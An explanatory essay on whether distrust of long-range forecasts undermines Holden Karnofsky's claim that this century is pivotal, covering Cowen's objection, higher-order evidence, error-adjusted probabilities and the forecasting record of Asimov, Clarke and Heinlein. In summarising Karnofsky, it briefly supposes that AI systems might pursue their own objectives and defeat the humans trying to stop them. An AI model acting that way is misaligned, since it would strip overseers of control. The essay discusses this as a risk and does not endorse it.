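# Does doubt about long-range prediction count against the claim that this century is pivotal?

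## What is the claim that this century is pivotal, and what is the general doubt about it?

A pivotal century is one whose events shape humanity's long-run future far more than a typical century's do. Some writers think the twenty-first century may be pivotal, and the boldest think it may matter more than any other, past or future. Their case rests mainly on artificial intelligence. If machines take over scientific discovery, the world could change as much within decades as people might otherwise expect over many centuries, and the result could last for a very long time.

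Many people who reject this case reply that nobody is good at predicting the distant future, so no argument of this kind deserves much trust. This is a general doubt, meaning distrust of a claim because it is a long-range forecast (a prediction about events ten or more years ahead), regardless of the argument for it. It differs from a specific objection, which is a reason to think that a particular premise or step of the argument is false.

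### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued at length in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, that this century is pivotal. His opening roadmap, *"Most important century" series*, gives the phrase "most important century" two parts. The first is that people will develop technologies this century that end the period in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events, and that this is the last chance to shape how the change happens. The second is that whatever becomes the main force will create highly stable civilizations that populate the galaxy for billions of years. Karnofsky thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. It mattered to him because it could go many ways and people alive now could affect which way it goes.

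Karnofsky's argument starts from transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he focused on one form of it, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA could be one system or a collection of systems, as long as it can do everything humans now do to speed up science and technology. He did not think this required a machine with every human ability, and he did not expect anyone to build it in a single project. He imagined that developers would train different systems, by trial and error, for different research jobs. Some would write papers or design manufacturing processes, some would judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and later some would manage the rest. He called this picture radically oversimplified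 and offered it as an aid to intuition.

The second step is an explosion in the rate of progress, which depends on a feedback loop. In Cold Takes' short summary of the argument, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky described how the loop worked for most of economic history. More resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. PASTA would restart it, because more resources would mean more AI systems, and those systems would have ideas, including ideas for making more and better AI systems. Unlike human researchers, they could also copy themselves and run at different speeds. On this account, the AI of 2021 did not set off the loop because it could do only part of the work of innovation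 and people still had to do the rest.

An explosion of this sort sounds less strange in the context of a long enough history. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, which introduces Karnofsky's series, reports that the world economy grew by less than 0.1 percent a year for the first 99 percent of human history and has grown by more than 2 percent a year since about 1800. Growth of a few percent a year feels normal only because everyone now alive grew up with it.

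Karnofsky expected very fast progress to lead to technologies such as "digital people", conscious people who exist as software, live in virtual environments and can copy themselves. Such a society might abolish disease and poverty, or it might give a few people absolute and permanent power over everyone else. Alternatively, AI systems might pursue objectives of their own and defeat the humans who try to stop them. Either way, the result could be a lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a regime, that becomes stable for a very long time. Karnofsky conceded that he could have said more about how complete the automation must be and how exactly AI would produce lock-in, and he wrote a further post on each.

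### The probabilities he gave

In *AI Timelines*, a September 2021 post, Karnofsky estimated a chance of more than 10 percent that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew on several lines of evidence. A survey of AI researchers implied roughly 20 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and 70 percent by 2100. The "biological anchors" method, which estimates when it will become affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, gave more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. Karnofsky disclosed that Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive, had produced many of the technical reports he relied on.

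Karnofsky's two-thirds probability covers only the arrival of transformative AI this century. In an earlier post in the series, *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, he gave two conditional estimates. If transformative AI arrives this century, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that humans as we know them would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that the new main force would be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying the three figures gives about 17 percent. He put the overall chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" at 15 to 30 percent.

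So a reader can disagree with Karnofsky in two different ways, by thinking his two-thirds far too high or by accepting it and doubting what he infers from it. He also claimed only that the chance of this century being the most important one is large enough to deserve much more attention than it gets, not that it probably is the most important.

### Cowen's question

The best-known short form of the general doubt comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022), a brief post he wrote as Russia placed its nuclear forces on alert during the invasion of Ukraine. Cowen judged nuclear war the greater danger by a wide margin, since nuclear weapons can do their damage without further invention. He was less sure about AI. He said that the topic made his head hurt, that he took no particular form of technological progress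 for granted on any time frame, and that most of human history had seen no economic growth at all. He then asked, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" and warned against answering from the thinkers who are famous because they got some big things right.

The warning is that a list of celebrated predictions makes prediction look easier than it is, because people remember the few prophets who guessed right and forget the many who guessed wrong. A fair answer has to draw on thinkers who were not chosen because their predictions succeeded.

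In a 2021 column quoted in Frank Diana's *Are We Living In The Most Important Century For Humanity?* (2021), Cowen wrote that people now alive and their children "may turn out to be especially important generations". His doubt is about how far anyone can trust a detailed account of what is coming.

Karnofsky took the question seriously enough to commission a study of past predictions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* also sets out the sceptical position in terms that a sceptic might accept. On this view, "even if we can't identify a particular weakness" in the arguments, there may still be reason to doubt that people can say anything meaningful about the long-run future, and we should set theories of the future aside and work on reducing suffering today or on raising humanity's general capabilities. That recommendation goes further than the doubt, since someone could share the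 doubt and still think that a poorly understood danger is worth some preparation.

### Five terms

Both sides of this dispute use a few ideas from probability, which a simple example can introduce. A builder promises to finish a kitchen by the end of March.

- **Base rate:** how often something has happened among comparable past cases. If 2 of the builder's last 10 kitchens were ready on time, the base rate is 20 percent.
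- **Reference class:** the set of past cases with which a new case is compared. The builder's own kitchens are one such set, and all the kitchens in the town are another, with perhaps a quite different base rate.
- **Prior:** the probability given to a claim before the evidence in question is considered. The owner might begin at 20 percent, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4.
- **Likelihood ratio:** how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that the cabinets are in by the middle of February, and that this happens with 60 percent of the kitchens that finish on time and 20 percent of those that finish late. The ratio is 3.
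- **Calibration:** the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. A builder who says "80 percent sure" about many jobs is well calibrated if about 80 percent of them finish on time.

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 percent. The cabinets make an on-time finish more likely, but the kitchen will still probably be late. If cabinets had gone in equally often on late and punctual jobs, the ratio would have been 1 and the owner would have learned nothing from them.

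### Three versions of the doubt

In conversation, the general doubt usually combines several complaints. Karnofsky wrote out a version for which he had some sympathy. In it, a listener objects that the whole thing is too wild and resembles self-delusion, that he does not trust himself to assess such claims, and that the people who discuss them are few, alike and insular. He asks for a call back once a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts has reached a consensus. This version and Cowen's question both mix together at least three separate doubts, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

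**Past predictors did badly.** Cowen's version of the doubt uses a base rate. It counts how many earlier long-range forecasts came true and treats the claim about this century as one more forecast of the same sort. The result depends on the count, the reference class, and what "badly" means. One could compare Karnofsky with all futurists, with careful ones only, or with people who made predictions about AI, a field with a reputation for hype. Karnofsky separates forecasters who were overconfident, a failure of calibration, from forecasters who could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. A forecaster can be overconfident and still be able to make such predictions.

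Someone who denies that AI can automate research, by contrast, is making a specific objection to the first step of the argument. They might think that laboratory work will always need human hands and judgement. This objection would be just as strong if every past futurist had been right, so Karnofsky would have to answer it with evidence or arguments about AI and research.

**The claim is too extraordinary to believe.** This doubt rests on a low prior rather than on the record of forecasters. Karnofsky compares it to how most people react when a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google. They may see no flaw in the business plan, but they know that almost none of the many start-ups end up anything like Google, so they want to hear what makes this one different. Similarly, most centuries cannot be the most important one, and most people who have claimed enormous stakes for their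 own cause must have been wrong. How low the prior should be is the subject of a separate debate over whether we live at the "hinge of history".

Matthew Barnett's criticisms, which Karnofsky reprinted with his answers in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, contest the evidence instead. Barnett pointed out that the biological anchors report assumed that the efficiency of computer hardware would double every 2.5 years, although doubling had recently taken closer to 3.5 years. Karnofsky answered that the report also included a conservative analysis, with a 3.5-year doubling time and a cap on total hardware gains, and that this still gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. Barnett also cited a survey in which the median date for the full automation of labour was 2138. Karnofsky replied that this figure came from a subset of the respondents and that he had meant the survey's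 main forecast. Both men were arguing about particular numbers, so better data could change either man's mind without their having to settle how surprising a pivotal century would be.

**An argument this long probably contains a mistake.** If an argument has six independent steps and each is 90 percent likely to hold, the chance that all six hold is only about 53 percent. Karnofsky partly accounted for this by setting conditional probabilities on his later steps. But the sceptic also worries about errors that nobody has noticed, which those probabilities therefore leave out. Clever people can argue persuasively for false conclusions. If they do so nearly as often as for true ones, the existence of a persuasive argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change a listener's view very little. The complaint that the discussion is small and insular adds to this worry, since fewer and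 more similar critics will catch fewer mistakes.

A critic making a specific objection identifies where the argument goes wrong. For example, a critic might accept everything up to the explosion in progress but deny lock-in, because future societies would go on changing as past ones have. Some criticism falls between general doubt and a specific objection. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Karnofsky's claims are vague, seem to shift, and lack the rigour he professes. This criticism targets his argument in particular, so it is more than distrust of long-range forecasts, though vagueness alone does not show that any premise is false.

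Karnofsky and Cowen partly talked past each other for this reason. In an email that Cowen published as Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky said he could not see how anyone gets much below a one-in-three chance of transformative AI this century, and that specific arguments for a date after 2100 seemed "reasonably close to nonexistent". He asked Cowen for his reasons if Cowen's figure was far lower. But Cowen's question about past thinkers was a reason to distrust arguments about dates in general, including Karnofsky's, rather than an argument for a later date. Cowen added no rebuttal and gave Karnofsky the last word, "for now".

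## Is it reasonable to doubt an argument without finding its flaw?

When Karnofsky asked Cowen for his reasons, he assumed that someone who rejects an argument should be able to say what is wrong with it. Cowen's question about past thinkers makes sense only if that is not always necessary. Their disagreement combines the question of whether someone who has looked for a flaw and found none must accept the conclusion with the question of whether that person may dismiss it and carry on as before. Someone who need not accept the conclusion can still give the argument some weight, and the hard part is working out how much. People often overlook this option and argue as though they may ignore any conclusion they don't have to accept.

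### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first posted in 2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended people who hear a good argument, cannot answer it, and still refuse to change their minds. He had learned to do this himself. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to those rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

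He escaped by reading other cranks. Each of them convinced him, but their theories contradicted one another, since Noah's Flood cannot be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of their arguments had to be false, so he could not rely on his sense of being convinced about ancient history. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and stop weighing the arguments himself. He reasons that he should keep his prior because false arguments convince him as easily as true ones.

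Alexander applies the policy himself only in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks most people should apply it far more widely, because otherwise any smooth talker could convince them of anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have evaluated them, because so many turn out to be wrong.

The most important detail in his story is that the theories were incompatible, because this showed him that convincing falsehoods were common. Karnofsky's readers can try the same test. Suppose a reader finds his case for explosive growth persuasive, and then finds a well-made case for a century of stagnation just as persuasive. The fact that Karnofsky persuaded her is then only weak evidence that he is right. It is somewhat stronger evidence if the rival case doesn't persuade her.

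*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* goes further in one place than its reasoning allows. Alexander writes that if someone brought him a good argument for a new account of the Early Bronze Age, he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that it was right. But an argument with no value as evidence leaves the prior unchanged, and the prior is seldom zero. If a reader gave this century a 5 percent chance of being pivotal before reading Karnofsky's series, and then decides that she cannot judge the series at all, she should still give it 5 percent.

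### What a failed search for flaws is worth

Most readers are less helpless than Alexander was with Velikovsky, but they still miss some mistakes. When they find no flaw in an argument, that is some evidence for its claim, but the evidence is weaker the more often false claims would pass the same inspection.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are true, so the prior for any one of them is 5 percent. If 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones come with arguments that look flawless, a reader will see no flaw in the arguments for 40 true claims and 190 false ones. Failing to find a flaw then raises the probability that a claim is true from 5 percent to about 17 percent. If 60 percent of the false claims come with such arguments, she will see no flaw in 610 cases, still with only 40 true claims among them, and the probability rises only to about 7 percent.

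These rates depend on the reader as much as on the claims. If an expert passed only 2 percent of the false claims, 40 of the 59 claims that passed would be true, or 68 percent. A less skilled reader also learns less from finding a flaw. If the reader who passes 20 percent of false claims finds a flaw, the probability that the claim is true falls from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. For the reader who passes 60 percent, it falls only to 2.6 percent.

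More readers help if they make different mistakes. If a second reader is as good as the first in the 17 percent case, works independently of her and also finds no flaw, the probability rises to about 46 percent. If he shares her training and blind spots, he will miss whatever she missed, and his agreement will add almost no evidence. This is the sensible part of the complaint that the people who discuss Karnofsky's claims are few and alike. One remedy would be to show the argument to hostile readers from other fields.

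These pass rates are all invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the real ones for arguments about the long-run future. A reader can still consider which figure is closer to her own rate. Someone who has never studied machine learning or the economics of growth has little reason to think she would notice a mistake in an argument that depends on both.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

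The English philosopher G. E. Moore faced arguments that nobody can know anything about the external world. He answered that he was more certain of knowing that he had a pencil in front of him than of any premise in the sceptic's argument. He concluded that at least one premise must be false, and he did not need to say which. Philosophers now call this a Moorean reply. It works because if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must also be false.

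In a valid argument, the probability that all the premises are true cannot be higher than the probability of the conclusion. A sceptic who doubts the conclusion without finding a flaw must therefore also doubt that the premises are all true. If she gives the conclusion of a five-premise argument a probability of 5 percent, she must give at most 5 percent to the premises all being true. Their separate chances of being false must then add up to at least 95 percentage points, an average of at least 19 points each. She cannot consider every premise 90 percent likely, but she can spread her doubt over all five without deciding which one is false.

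The same constraint applies to Karnofsky's three estimates, which multiply to about 17 percent. A listener who accepts all three but gives the conclusion 1 percent contradicts herself. To be consistent, she has to lower at least one estimate, for example by cutting all three to about 22 percent or cutting one much more sharply.

Moore's reply was strong because he could see the pencil, but nobody can observe that the twenty-first century is not pivotal. The sceptic is confident of this because she thinks pivotal centuries must be rare, so her Moorean reply can be no stronger than her case for a low prior.

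Jeremy Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, extends this kind of reply to controversial questions, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. His argument has three steps:

1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you have met an argument against it, found every step compelling and failed to expose a flaw. Zeno's argument that nothing moves is like this, and people who cannot answer it still know that things move.
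2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you should not drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

So if you know that an argument's conclusion is false, you know that the argument is misleading and you should disregard it. Fantl adds that a lack of expertise can make it easier to know this. The pass rates above help explain why. An amateur expects to find no flaw whether or not there is one, so she learns little when she finds none.

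Fantl's reasoning includes a step from the dogmatism paradox, which Gilbert Harman and Saul Kripke made famous. If knowing something entitles you to ignore all evidence against it, then once you know a thing you need never listen again, which seems absurd. Fantl accepts that this result is unpalatable but holds that it is sometimes right. He permits ignoring an argument only for people who know that the argument's conclusion is false, and he concedes that his advice is incomplete for anyone who cannot tell whether they know. This condition matters more than the paradox to the debate about this century, because hardly any careful sceptic claims to know that this century is not pivotal. Cowen, for example, claimed only that he took no particular course of technological progress for granted.

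### Evidence about the person reasoning

A person can also have reason to doubt an argument without suspecting any premise, because of something she has learned about her own reliability. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) contrasts it with an updated weather forecast, which gives you reason to change your mind about whether tomorrow will be sunny but no reason to think you reasoned badly before.

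The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of the usual example. A pilot named Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence does support this, to a degree of 99 percent. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height get them right only half the time. Rechecking her calculations won't show whether they are right, because a hypoxic pilot might well miss the errors again.

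Many philosophers say Aisha should now be far less confident in her answer, perhaps only 50 percent. They usually combine two principles. *Independence* requires her to set aside the disputed calculation when she judges how reliable she is. Otherwise she could reason that she must be immune to hypoxia because her answer is right. *Calibration* then requires her to match her confidence to the reliability she should expect of someone in her position.

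Other philosophers disagree. "Steadfast" theorists say that Aisha should stay confident, because thin air has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. The usual reply is that it would be irresponsible of her to fly passengers over the Pacific on that basis. "Level-splitters" say that she should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably does not support that confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who did this on many flights could use her own conclusions to credit herself with an excellent record, and so convince herself that she was never impaired. Philosophers also dispute the principles of independence and calibration, so anyone who follows these principles seems to have reason to doubt them. Adam Elga would exempt such basic principles from doubt, while David Christensen holds that a principle can bind even a person who has good reason to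 doubt it.

If the calibrators are right, as the case of the passengers suggests, it can be reasonable to doubt an argument without finding its flaw. But Aisha knows how often pilots in her position go wrong, while many general doubters have no comparable figure. Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish the demand that you give up a belief unless you have independent reason to trust yourself from the milder demand that you give it up if you have independent reason to think you are mistaken. They argue that only the stricter demand leads to scepticism about nearly everything. Someone who tells Karnofsky only that he has not proved himself reliable is making the stricter demand. Someone who shows him that forecasters like him have usually failed is making the milder one, which requires evidence from their record.

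Higher-order evidence can also cast doubt on the opposite conclusion. Joshua DiPaolo points out that such evidence typically does not depend on the content of the belief it undermines. If Aisha had concluded that she was short of fuel, hypoxia would have given her just as much reason to doubt that. Likewise, if people are bad at predicting the distant future, there is as much reason to doubt a confident prediction that the rest of this century will be ordinary as there is to doubt Karnofsky's. The sceptic can still give a pivotal century a low probability, but she must support it with something other than her own forecast, such as a base rate.

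### The arithmetic of long arguments

Even a reader who doesn't know the subject can treat an argument's length as a warning sign. If premises are independent and each is 90 percent likely to be true, five have about a 59 percent chance of all being true, and ten have about a 35 percent chance. Every premise of a ten-premise argument can therefore look plausible even though at least one is probably false. For all ten to have a 90 percent chance of being true, each would have to be about 99 percent likely.

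Even in physics, a small chance of error at each step matters. In 1999 physicists estimated the danger that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, would produce "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, counted around 30 steps in the calculation. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

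Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities is misleading, however, when the premises depend on one another. Five premises that are each 90 percent likely can have a joint probability anywhere between 50 and 90 percent, depending on how they are connected. For example, if AI systems can design good experiments, it becomes more likely that they can also judge whether a paper contains errors. The correct method is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, and then multiply. Karnofsky's later estimates already have this form, so a critic who lowers them further just because the argument is long may be counting the same doubt twice.

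It also misleads when several arguments support the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 35 percent chance of being sound, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them is. Ord and his co-authors praised a later study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva for using several arguments in this way. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wanted to show that the collider could not make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They first argued that such black holes would decay at once. If that was wrong, they argued, black holes stable enough to be dangerous would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have shown the danger. If that was wrong too, they argued from the survival of old, dense stars that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

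The routes in Karnofsky's case are only partly independent. A small group of people might lock in their power, or AI systems might pursue their own objectives, and either could shape the long-run future without the other. But both depend on transformative AI, so both fail if it does not arrive.

The number of steps in an argument also depends partly on how it is presented. A critic can make almost any claim, or its denial, look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. For this to be an ordinary century, AI must stall, advance without causing explosive progress, or cause explosive progress whose effects fade. The probabilities of these alternatives add instead of multiplying, but each alternative has its own premises that a critic could list.

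### If the argument is unsound

If an argument is only 35 percent likely to be sound, its conclusion may still be more than 35 percent likely to be true, because people often reach true conclusions by bad arguments. To estimate that probability, a reader also needs to know how likely the conclusion would be if the argument were unsound.

Ord and colleagues wrote this down for estimates of catastrophic risk. With X for the event in question, the formula is:

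P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

The fallback, P(X | unsound), is the probability of the event given that the argument for the estimate is unsound. The argument is sound if the theory behind the estimate and the model built on that theory are adequate, and the calculations are correct.

Suppose an argument gives a 50 percent chance of some event. A reader thinks the argument is 40 percent likely to be sound, and she would fall back on an estimate of 5 percent if it were not. The sound case contributes 20 percentage points (0.5 × 0.4) and the unsound case contributes 3 (0.05 × 0.6), so her overall estimate is 23 percent. That is slightly under half the argument's figure and more than four times her fallback. The table shows the results for other inputs.

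| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 5% | about 3% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |

In the third row, the event still has a 20 percent probability, even though the fallback is zero and the argument has only a 40 percent chance of being sound. To dismiss the argument entirely and put the event below 1 percent, a reader would have to think the argument less than 2 percent likely to be sound. Being unable to tell whether the argument is right does not support such a confident judgement.

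In the last two rows, the formula raises the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg devised it mainly for such cases, and the last row is their own example. In it, scientists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure. Unreliability moves an estimate towards the fallback, whether that is higher or lower. It moves the estimate towards zero only if the fallback is zero, which is justified for very few claims about the future.

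Some probability estimates are so low that almost any allowance for error far exceeds them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same point to the law, recounts that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the chance of a mistake behind such a figure were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a mistake were also one in a trillion. The overall chance of disaster would be 10⁻²⁴, which is ten thousand trillion times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

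Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals do, and they regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious error. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11 percent of statistical results. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's long survival without accounting for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

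Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about. A contemporary would have been right to doubt his figure, even without being able to identify this flaw. Arguments about the next several centuries have much less support from tested theory than Kelvin's had, so it would be odd to think them more secure.

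Only a model's output should go into the formula as P(X | sound), because what someone believes all things considered already allows for error. In a comment on a 2014 post by Karnofsky, Carl Shulman complained that people often fail to say which of the two they are giving. Karnofsky drew his two-thirds from several methods and presented it as his overall view, so a reader who discounts it for his uncertainty as well as her own may discount too much. The fallback is harder to settle, because it depends on which past cases resemble this one and on how rare pivotal centuries are.

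### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky wrote the GiveWell post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) seven years before his series on the most important century. Much of the post defends people who decline to act on arguments like the ones he later made. He wanted to explain what he meant when he told someone that he saw no problem with their reasoning but was not giving it much weight.

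In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each part and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as expert opinion, the record of similar plans and an explicit calculation, and limits the influence of each according to how robust it is. Karnofsky used "robustness" to mean roughly the odds that a view would stay the same if the person had more information, perspectives and intelligence.

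His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker multiplies the tiny improvement in the odds by the enormous number of future lives. She then cuts the result by 95 percent because it is speculative, and again to account for doubts about the organisation and the views of experts. The space charity can still win, because the number of lives is so large. A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one weak point in the space charity's favour. She chooses the vaccines because expert opinion and the record of similar charities favour them, and she trusts both more than the calculation.

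Karnofsky gave several reasons for preferring cluster thinking when making decisions. One is that a single badly estimated step can ruin a sequence. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. It rests on ten propositions, each of which Hanson thought 50 to 80 percent likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives between 0.1 and 11 percent, but if one of them should have been one in 100,000, that result would be far too high. Karnofsky also noted that successful forecasting systems tend to combine many models and give less weight to any that is far out of line with the rest. Finally, he imagined a drunk person who finds a chain of reasoning in favour of jumping from a height. That person should limit how far any argument can move him, because he would judge any adjustment for his drunkenness with the same impaired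 mind.

Cluster thinking concerns decisions more than beliefs. Karnofsky said that it does not turn speculative probabilities into very low ones, and that a cluster thinker can choose the vaccines without settling how likely space colonisation is. Someone who uses it to set aside the claim that this century is pivotal has limited the claim's influence on her actions, but has not shown that the claim is improbable. Whether she should limit that influence is a question about how to act under doubt.

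Robert Wiblin and Helen Toner raised good objections in the comments under the post. Wiblin imagined that astronomers discover the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. A cluster thinker has capped the weight she gives to "space is huge", so the discovery would not change her choice of charity. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers fail less often but that their failures come when the stakes are highest. Karnofsky replied that ignoring the discovery could be rational, and that the drunk man's reasoning was plainly bad judgement rather than a good bet that usually loses. Toner worried that a person who answers every refutation with another vague reason may be weighing many perspectives or may be rationalising. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other.

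One way to tell whether a sceptic is weighing an argument or has already made up her mind is to ask what would change her mind. Karnofsky answered that an advocate should reduce the uncertainty in the argument, instead of merely showing that nobody has found a flaw, and should look for separate arguments that reach the same conclusion in different ways. If such evidence would make the sceptic less doubtful, she is weighing the argument.

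### True arguments that sound wrong

A policy of ignoring surprising arguments would also exclude the correct ones. Human cells have 46 chromosomes, but as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg mention, biologists consistently counted 48 for more than 30 years. A biologist who counted correctly during that time would have contradicted every authority, and following Alexander's advice to trust the professors would have meant discarding the correct count.

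Karnofsky himself at first resisted several arguments that looked to him like naive chains of logic. They were the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, the case for letting more people move across borders to work, and the views of some effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) about which global catastrophes are most worrying. He changed his mind when he found that the advocates of these arguments had researched the steps far more thoroughly than he had assumed. He says he was right to discount arguments that lacked support but had underestimated how much support these had.

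Such examples prove less than they seem to. Cowen's warning about famous prophets also applies to famous heretics, because far more ideas have been rejected rightly than wrongly. The chromosome count shows that the policy can lead to error, but not how often it does.

Alexander accepts that his policy has a drawback. He thinks people who never develop his kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade everyone else to consider it. His policy therefore suits a layman better than a specialist. A layman loses little by trusting biologists about the number of chromosomes, provided that some biologists are still willing to count them for themselves.

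## How accurate were past futurists?

Answering Cowen's question about past thinkers requires collecting old predictions without favouring the famous successes, grading them, and calculating the hit rate, which is the share of graded predictions that came true. Several people have done this, with widely different results. For the American inventor Ray Kurzweil alone, estimates range from about 3 percent to 86 percent. Much of the difference comes from which predictions were chosen and how they were graded.

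### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Karnofsky commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a small research firm, to count how often past futurists had been right. He wanted forecasters who had thought and written about something like advances in AI, but who had not become famous for being right. He chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. By his account, he vaguely remembered the phrase, searched for it online, and took the names that came up after quickly checking that they had made relevant predictions. He says he did not try the exercise on anyone else and discard the result. He had an interest in the outcome, because a very poor record would have strengthened the case against his own series.

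Arb gathered 475 files of the writers' books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and left out the fiction. Over about eight weeks, it searched the files by hand and with pattern-matching software, and hired contractors to help score the hundreds of predictions it found. The graders marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They noted whether it concerned what a technology could do or how technology would affect the economy or culture, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 was something people already generally knew, 3 was speculation that followed an existing trend, and 5 was a prediction with no trend to go on.

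Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so graders often had to judge whether something had happened by a deadline the writer never set.

Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The table shows Arb's grades for these predictions and the hit rate calculated in two ways.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate if the ambiguous group failed |
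|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the more generous calculation. The figures in the last column are lower bounds, because some of the ambiguous predictions and near misses deserve at least partial credit. Counting all of them as correct would give 56 percent for Asimov, 54 for Clarke and 39 for Heinlein. Asimov's hit rate can therefore change by 21 percentage points depending on how his 14 doubtful cases are graded. These bounds also assume that the other grades are right, and some of those are open to dispute too.

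In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works. He also expected people to use telephone screens to study documents and read books. Arb marked both predictions correct, but marked him wrong for expecting ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly predicted in 1964 that satellites would let someone conduct business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London, but in 1949 he wrongly expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it. Some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would travel through time.

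Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Heinlein unserious and Clarke somewhere in between. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". That is a fair description of the totals, but it doesn't show how hard the predictions were, and anyone can get a high hit rate by making easy ones.

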